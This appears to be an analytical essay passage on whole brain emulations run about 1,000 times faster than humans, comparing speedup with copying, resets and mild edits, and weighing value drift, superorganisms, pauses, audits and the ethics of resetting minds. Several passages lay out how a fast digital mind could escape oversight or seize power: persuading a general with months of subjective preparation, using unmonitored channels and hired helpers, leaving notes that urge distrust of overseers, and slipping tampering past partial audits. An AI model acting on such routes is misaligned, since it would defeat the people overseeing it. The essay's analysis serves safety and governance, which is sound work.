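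Power may also have opposing effects on how people treat their subordinates. *Why Not All the Powerful Abuse?* reports a field study of leaders and an experiment in which 197 part-time business students in eastern China imagined themselves in a role. It attributes abusive behaviour to the balance between psychological distance, which makes it easier to mistreat subordinates, and self-control, which makes it harder. That balance depended on how far people thought of themselves as separate from others. Neither study is strong evidence, because the field study used shortened questionnaires and the experiment used imagined situations. But a thousandfold difference in speed would surely increase psychological distance, and there is no obvious reason it would increase self-control as much.

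Some of the best evidence about the loss of outside checks comes from United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) reports that they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million, between November 1997 and the end of 2002. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 each per year, while those from Scandinavia, Canada and Japan had none. In late 2002 the city began to confiscate the diplomatic plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98 per cent.

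This result gives some support to both sides. Character, or at least upbringing, made a large difference when nobody could punish the diplomats, as the revealing view predicts, but enforcement had an even larger effect. Violations also rose the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, especially among those from countries with little corruption, who gradually learned that they didn't need the good habits they had arrived with. An emulation running at k = 1,000 would live through the equivalent of a four-year posting in 35 hours.

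None of these studies tested a power gap close to the one between a person at k = 1,000 and everybody else. The experiments involved a handful of followers and small sums of money, and the diplomats' offences were parking violations. The studies support a prediction only about direction. More power and weaker enforcement usually make behaviour somewhat worse, by an amount that varies a great deal between people. A project could use that variation by choosing candidates who had behaved well when they couldn't be punished. Such a record is better evidence than an interview, but it wouldn't show how they would behave after a thousand subjective years in that position.

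### How much a slow world holds back a fast mind

One comparison from discussions of AI risk uses a slow-motion film, shot from an arriving train, of people on a station platform who look almost like statues. The viewer then imagines machines that think ten million times faster than we do, surrounded by nearly motionless humans whom they could take apart for materials as we do plants. A calculation from the camera's frame rate suggests that the film is slowed only about 26 times, so people would already seem barely alive to a mind running at far below 1,000 times human speed.

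The film leaves out that everything else on the platform is slow too. Critics of the comparison replied that a mind running 100 times faster can't do things 100 times faster in the physical world. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so moving the same machine 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. A fast mind that took over a military drone would remove the usual wait for a human to approve each shot, but the drone would still fly only as fast as its motors allow. Human helpers have to sleep, travel and be persuaded. The same bottleneck limits how much speed helps a laboratory biologist.

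Speed still helps a great deal in dealing with slow people. If a human takes ten seconds to speak and ten to listen, the exchange lasts 20,000 subjective seconds for an emulation running at k = 1,000. An emulation that gave each exchange a minute of attention could hold about 330 conversations at once. It could earn money at hundreds of remote jobs and hire people for work that required a physical presence. Doing this secretly would require many unmonitored communication channels, and the owners control the channels at the start.

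Spying and missing information would also hold back a fast mind, but they would affect its opponents too. One defender of the comparison asked critics to imagine a war in which one side gets only four days a year. People facing an opponent at k = 100 would be in roughly that position, and at k = 1,000 they would get less than nine hours a year.

Whether slow people can stop a plan depends on how long its physical steps take compared with the time they need to notice and respond, and the planner's speed of thought has little effect on either. A chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide, so anyone who objects has time to act. Moving money, using a stolen password or persuading an official takes minutes or hours. The pace of the physical world therefore limits what a fast emulation can build much more than what it can take over. The emulation would need years to raise an army from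 nothing, but it could try to persuade a general who already had one during an afternoon phone call, with seven subjective months to choose its words.

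## Speed compared with copying, short runs and small edits

People who want a great deal of thinking done could get it without having one mind live through all of it. Hardware that runs one person at k = 1,000 produces 1,000 subjective years of thought per calendar year. Its owners could instead use it to run 1,000 copies of the person at human speed, or 100 copies at ten times human speed. They could also run one copy at k = 1,000 and reset it after every subjective year, or every 8.8 hours of real time.

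### Four ways to spend a thousand years

All four options leave the brain's rule F unchanged. The proof that pace makes no difference also covers copies, because a copy starts in the original's state and follows the same rule, so it has the same motives when it is made. (A reset changes the state by hand, which strictly counts as redesign, but it restores a state the emulation was really in.) So the fact that speed leaves the brain unaltered is no reason to prefer it to copying. The options differ in what happens afterwards.

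| | One mind at k = 1,000 | 1,000 copies at k = 1 | 100 copies at k = 10 | One mind at k = 1,000, reset yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the brain's rule | None | None | None | None |
| Subjective years each lives in a calendar year | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1, a thousand times over |
| Typical drift, as a multiple of one year's drift | 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 at most |
| Wait while a human says a ten-second sentence | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
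| Subjective time between a supervisor's daily visits | 2.7 years | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years, broken up by resets |
| Longest unbroken line of work in a calendar year | 1,000 years | 1 year | 10 years | 1 year |

The drift figures come from the random-step model, with nothing pulling the value back. Of a thousand copies, the one that moves furthest in a bad direction would typically end the year about 3.2 steps from where it started, a tenth of the distance the single fast mind typically drifts. The gap closes if people have a stable character that pulls the value back. With a pull of 5 per cent a year, the fast mind's typical drift also levels off at 3.2 steps.

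Copies at human speed can talk to people normally and grow old alongside them, but they have to share their relatives. If a thousand copies shared one sister and she had dinner with a different copy every night, each would see her once every 2.7 years.

The reset mind is as cut off from people running at normal speed as one that is never reset, but never for more than a subjective year. The Mars-500 crew spent 520 days in partly similar conditions, so there is some evidence about how a person would cope with a year of this, but none about how they would cope in the fifth century of a continuous run.

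Copies do badly at work that has to happen in order. If a project needs W subjective years of work in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes L of them, then copies running at speed k on this budget need at least

max(W/1,000, L/k) calendar years.

For a project with W = 1,000 and L = 20, the fast mind finishes in one year, the hundred copies in two, and the thousand copies in twenty. In general, a hundred copies at k = 10 lose no time as long as the longest chain is no more than a hundredth of the total work. (This assumes that the rest divides neatly and that the copies waste no time in meetings.)

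The reset mind can leave notes for its next run, but each run has to read them. If a year's work takes 1 per cent of a year to read, a run that inherits W years of results has only 1 − 0.01W years left to add to them. The total after n runs is then

100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) years

which comes to 63 years after a hundred runs and never passes 100. By the end of the calendar year, the owners have paid for a thousand years of work and received a hundred. Good summaries would raise that limit a lot, since nobody has to learn calculus from Newton's papers. Some skills don't fit into notes at all, though, and a mind that forgets every year can't complete a ten-year apprenticeship. The owners could let it serve the apprenticeship once and reset it to graduation day from then on, at the price of ten years' drift.

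Notes can also carry drift from one run to the next. An emulation that comes to distrust its overseers during one run can leave notes arguing that its successor should distrust them too.

Present hardware favours copying an emulation over speeding it up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the connections between chips limit an emulation to about five times human speed. If so, 1,000 years of thought per calendar year takes at least 200 copies. Copying does need more memory, and a thousand copies at 4 petabytes each would fill 4 exabytes.

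For most kinds of work, the hundred copies at k = 10 look like the best option. Ten years is a familiar span of human life, and most long projects can do without the lost sequential depth.

### Copies that act as one

Copying an emulation creates dangers that speeding up a single one does not. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will each accept deletion for their shared aims.

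The economic attraction is that an owner can save an emulation when it is rested and interested in the job, then start a copy from that saved state whenever a short task comes in. The owner deletes the copy once the task is done. The copies are never tired, bored or asleep, and Shulman thinks using them might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson similarly expects copies that last no longer than a working day to do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. Unlike an emulation that minded being deleted, a member of a superorganism wouldn't try to escape.

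Some people alive today might qualify. Shulman points to soldiers who would die for their country, and to people who would count a copy's survival as their own. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought you die.

Superorganisms are very good at keeping motives fixed. Owners can put copies of a saved state through psychological tests and staged temptations, observe the emulated brain directly, and replace each copy before experience changes it. But these methods work for any motives. A ruler could staff the army, the civil service and the police with copies of one loyal saved state, and use them to uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Shulman imagines enough copies to assign one to every other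 resident.

A group of copies would also be good at keeping secrets, because copies don't decide independently. If the original would have kept quiet, nearly all of them probably will. By comparison, if a thousand conspirators each had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling somebody, the probability that nobody talked would be about 1 in 23,000.

Shulman also gives an example from war. Suppose a country could destroy its rival with a surprise attack, but the retaliation would kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might consider the attack worthwhile, because it could build new hardware with the spoils and replace its lost members from saved states.

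Selection bears most directly on whether motives stay human. In a competitive market, people would make more copies until a copy's wages barely covered the rent on its hardware. Even a modest advantage in productivity would then let one kind of emulation outbid the rest, and Shulman expects emulations willing to be deleted to have that advantage. Hanson made much the same prediction in his Extropy essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Even if every copy were perfectly faithful to its original, the population could end up consisting of extremely unusual people.

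A single project running a fixed number of copies of a carefully chosen person doesn't face this pressure, at least until it has competitors. Shulman also sees a possible benefit, because groups with stable, matching values could enforce agreements that ordinary states can't. For example, two rival powers might let joint teams of emulated inspectors into every building if the inspectors returned to a saved state afterwards, taking no secrets home. He advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, since they may shape what follows.

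### A mild edit or a long life

An engineer might slightly raise an emulation's attention or steady its mood, much as a drug does. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this emulation modulation, and doctors can already use drugs to influence people's motives to a limited extent. Such an edit counts as redesign, though the boundary is a little odd, since virtual coffee would also alter the brain's chemistry, through the simulated stomach, and few people would call providing coffee a redesign.

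A mild edit at human speed could change a person less than a millennium of unedited life. In the random-step model, take an edit that moves a value by five times a typical year's drift, and follow it with one year at k = 1. The combined change is typically

√(5² + 1²) = 5.1 steps.

Over a thousand unedited years, a person's character changes by 3.2 to 32 steps, depending on how strongly it is anchored. The edit is a much smaller change than this if character drifts freely, but a larger one if character is strongly anchored. Nobody knows which is true of people over a thousand years.

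Evidence from medicine suggests such edits can be sizeable. In 2017 the psychologist Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies of treatments such as therapy and medication, and found that personality traits shifted by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. By comparison, the Americans whom Damian and colleagues followed took fifty years to shift by half a standard deviation. However, many of the patients had been ill, so part of their change was probably a return to how they used to be.

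The comparison makes the edit look better than it should in one respect, because the model includes only the value that somebody thought to measure. An adjustment that sharpens attention might also make the person slower to notice that a colleague is upset. Shulman expects most experiments of this kind to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, with occasional successes. Hanson is less worried, and thinks the brain's complexity would protect the major human capacities, while tweaks would more likely weaken inclinations, such as those for art, sex or parenting.

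Human speed does make mistakes easier to catch. An edited emulation at k = 1 takes a calendar year to live through a year, so friends and doctors can watch it throughout. The engineers can also undo the edit, provided that the person still wants them to. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that a change of motives can remove the wish to reverse it. They suggest that an earlier saved version of the person could observe the effects and approve or veto the change. After one year at human speed, that version would have only a year of events to catch up on.

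One mild edit of this sort, supervised by a doctor, seems to threaten someone's humanity less than a thousand years alone at high speed. A policy of mild edits may still be unsafe, because somebody, often an employer, chooses each edit and can benefit from it, which isn't true of random drift. Shulman expects competition to force the adoption of edits that raise output, even when they also raise the risk of madness or altered values.

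### Keeping the speed and limiting its effects

Owners who need high speed can still restrict how much of it an emulation gets. A legal speed limit would be the most direct restriction. *The Age of Em* lists overly fast ems among the likely market failures, which suggests that competition would push speeds higher than is good for everyone. A hundred copies at k = 10 use about as much power as one mind at k = 1,000, so inspectors couldn't enforce a limit by reading the electricity meter and would have to look inside the computer. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that see everything, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard their memories of the visit.

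Pauses are cheaper than they look. If supervisors stop an emulation at k = 1,000 for one calendar day after each subjective year, its average speed is

8,766 hours ÷ (8.8 + 24 hours) ≈ 270.

Stopping the emulation for a day after every subjective month would bring its average speed down to about 30 times real time. Pausing doesn't make the emulation more isolated, because it doesn't experience the pause, and it can't act while the supervisors are thinking. The supervisors still have to judge a year of someone's life in a day, from records that may not show what the person was planning.

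Pauses don't help with loneliness. Slowing down to see people does, but at k = 1,000 even one hour per subjective month cuts the overall speed by more than half. Companions running at the same speed avoid that loss, but they have to share the same computing capacity. Ten people at k = 100 use as much computing as one at k = 1,000, and each then lives a hundred years per calendar year instead of a thousand. The ten should probably be different people, because copies of one person share the same blind spots.

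One safeguard is to keep a copy of the person as originally scanned. Engineers can wake that copy at any point in the run and ask whether the emulation's changes are acceptable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) proposes that an institution facing a new or high-stakes decision start up several fully reset copies, brief them in different ways, and let them discuss what to do. Some of the copies could also advise on how to brief the others, which makes it harder for one slanted summary to determine the outcome.

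A majority vote removes most random errors. If each of nine judges has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand cases. But voting doesn't correct a prejudice that all the judges share from the original person, because all nine will vote in line with it.

Judges also need to understand the case, which sometimes takes years, and by then they have started to drift too. For long tasks, Finnveden and colleagues suggest leaving the experienced mind in place and having minds with less context supervise it. The supervisors might not understand why it chose one design over another, but they could stop it from doing something catastrophic. If even that failed, an institution could forbid the kinds of thinking that shift values, or in the extreme case halt philosophy altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an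 institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But they are discussing institutions built from advanced AI, whose makers might be able to read its thoughts, so their estimate is probably too optimistic for a project that relies on emulated brains nobody fully understands.

### What a reset does to the person

Whatever makes a reset useful to the owners is also done to a person. Bradley and Saad (2025) explore this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* through a fictional emulation called Emma. A company builds her around 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then stages chances for her to escape or copy herself. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so that she never has time to form a subversive plan.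 The staff find that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including destruction, deception, brainwashing and confinement. They argue that we would consider the standard ways of making a mind safe terrible if somebody used them on a human, so anyone who uses them on an emulation owes a justification. They don't claim that making an emulation safe by ethical means is impossible.

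How bad a reset is depends partly on its length. Shulman compares losing a day to waking up with no memory of a night of carousing, and Hanson expects ems to think of short-lived copies similarly, as parts of their lives they choose not to remember. Losing a year is harder to dismiss, because someone can fall in love or change their mind about God in that time. The yearly reset in the four-way comparison would erase a thousand such years in every calendar year.

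Consent helps more here than it does for Emma, because an adult who volunteers for a scan can read the terms and sign, while Emma could not agree in advance to the process that made her able to agree to anything. But Bradley and Saad also point out that consent at one stage doesn't guarantee consent later. Medical researchers have to let a subject withdraw at any time. If an emulation withdraws in its eleventh month, the reset replaces the person who refused with the earlier version who agreed. After a calendar year, the owners would have a thousand consents, and any emulation that objected would be gone. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent protects people poorly when owners can copy whoever is unusually compliant.

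The owners could store each year-old version instead of erasing it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early digital minds so that society can compensate them once it is safe to do so. A thousand versions at 4 petabytes each would fill about 130,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes, which is expensive but possible. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, because someone has to guarantee that nobody will ever delete them. Storing only the starting state and the inputs would take much less space, since rerunning them would recreate the same person. But that person would have to live the year again, and if two runs contain twice as much experience as one, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, any misery in that year would happen twice.

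Retiring old versions would be kinder than storing them. If every yearly version retired to a life at human speed, the retirees would need as much computing as the project after one calendar year, and twice as much after two. Few owners would pay for that much computing, although they could reduce it by running the retirees more slowly.

Confinement raises a similar problem. Bradley and Saad argue that prison wrongs an innocent person however much freedom there is inside it. A volunteer in a sealed virtual office is more like a submariner than a prisoner, at least until the volunteer asks to leave. A Gizmodo article on Anders Sandberg's thoughts about the ethics of emulation raises the idea of "time-rate rights", including a right to live in real time to take part in non-digital society. This right would give a fast emulation a way out of its confinement. Running it at k = 1 would take only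 a thousandth of the computing, but the owners would lose their worker.

A speed limit is much easier to defend. Bradley and Saad consider it wrong to stunt someone's abilities for other people's benefit, but a person who came from an ordinary brain and now thinks ten times faster has hardly been stunted. A pause that the emulation knows about in advance is also much easier to defend. However, the safeguards that interfere least with the person also reduce speed the most.

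These objections still matter even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 per cent chance to Emma having moral interests comparable to a human's. Because so many subjective years are at stake, they think even that chance is serious enough to require a justification.

### Whether anyone would stop at speed

Suppose a project adopts a firm rule that its emulations may run faster but nobody may redesign them. An auditor can check in minutes that the program implementing F matches the original, using a digital fingerprint that changes if a single character does. A fingerprint can't show whether somebody has tampered with the emulation's memories, because learning changes its state all the time. But if the owners record every input and random number, the auditor can rerun a stretch of the emulation's life from a saved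 state and see whether it ends in the same place. Rerunning the whole record would double the computing bill, while rerunning 1 per cent of it would catch a single act of tampering only about 1 per cent of the time.

A sped-up emulation has to keep the rule for a very long subjective time. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance each subjective year of deciding to break the rule, the chance that it does so within a thousand such years is 63 per cent. A thousand copies running at human speed for one year live through the same total, so on the same assumption they are just as likely to include a rule-breaker. But that copy would have less than a year to act, among colleagues and police who think as fast as it does. A mind that is reset each year is more predictable, since a person who keeps the rule through the year once will probably keep it through most repetitions.

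Salamon doubts that a world with emulations can be stable, even if nobody edits a brain. She reasons that if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so such a world ends either in a general AI or in some lasting halt to research. A ban on redesigning emulations wouldn't stop them from building a general AI, because they could write one from scratch without editing any brain.

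The route might be short. For example, an AI project might take twenty years at human speed, including two years of waiting for computers and experiments. At a speedup of k = 1,000, the eighteen years of thinking would take under a week, but the waiting would still take two years, so the whole project would take about two years.

Hanson disagrees with Salamon about the mechanism. In *The Age of Em*, the em economy doubles many times before software reaches human level, and AI is then quite unlikely to explode in one place and take over the world. He also assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, and AI has since advanced far more quickly than emulation has. Yet he guesses, extrapolating from earlier eras, that the age of emulations might last only a year or two by the calendar. A typical em at k = 1,000 would experience that as one or two thousand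 years, but governments would have very little time to write laws.

None of this refutes Salamon's case for emulation, because she never proposed stopping at emulation. She says that business as usual isn't stable either, and asks whether a period of fast human minds would improve the odds of a good outcome. An unstable period can be useful if people spend it preparing. It offers much less to anyone who hoped to get superhuman ability from speed alone and never face the problem of building an inhuman mind safely.

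To permanently limit enhancement to speed, somebody would have to stop both redesign and AI research everywhere. The people under this ban would have a thousand subjective years each calendar year to look for a way around it. Shulman thinks that superorganisms could enforce such rules, using police whose commanders reset them to a saved state before their loyalties could change. The public would then have to trust whoever chose that state.
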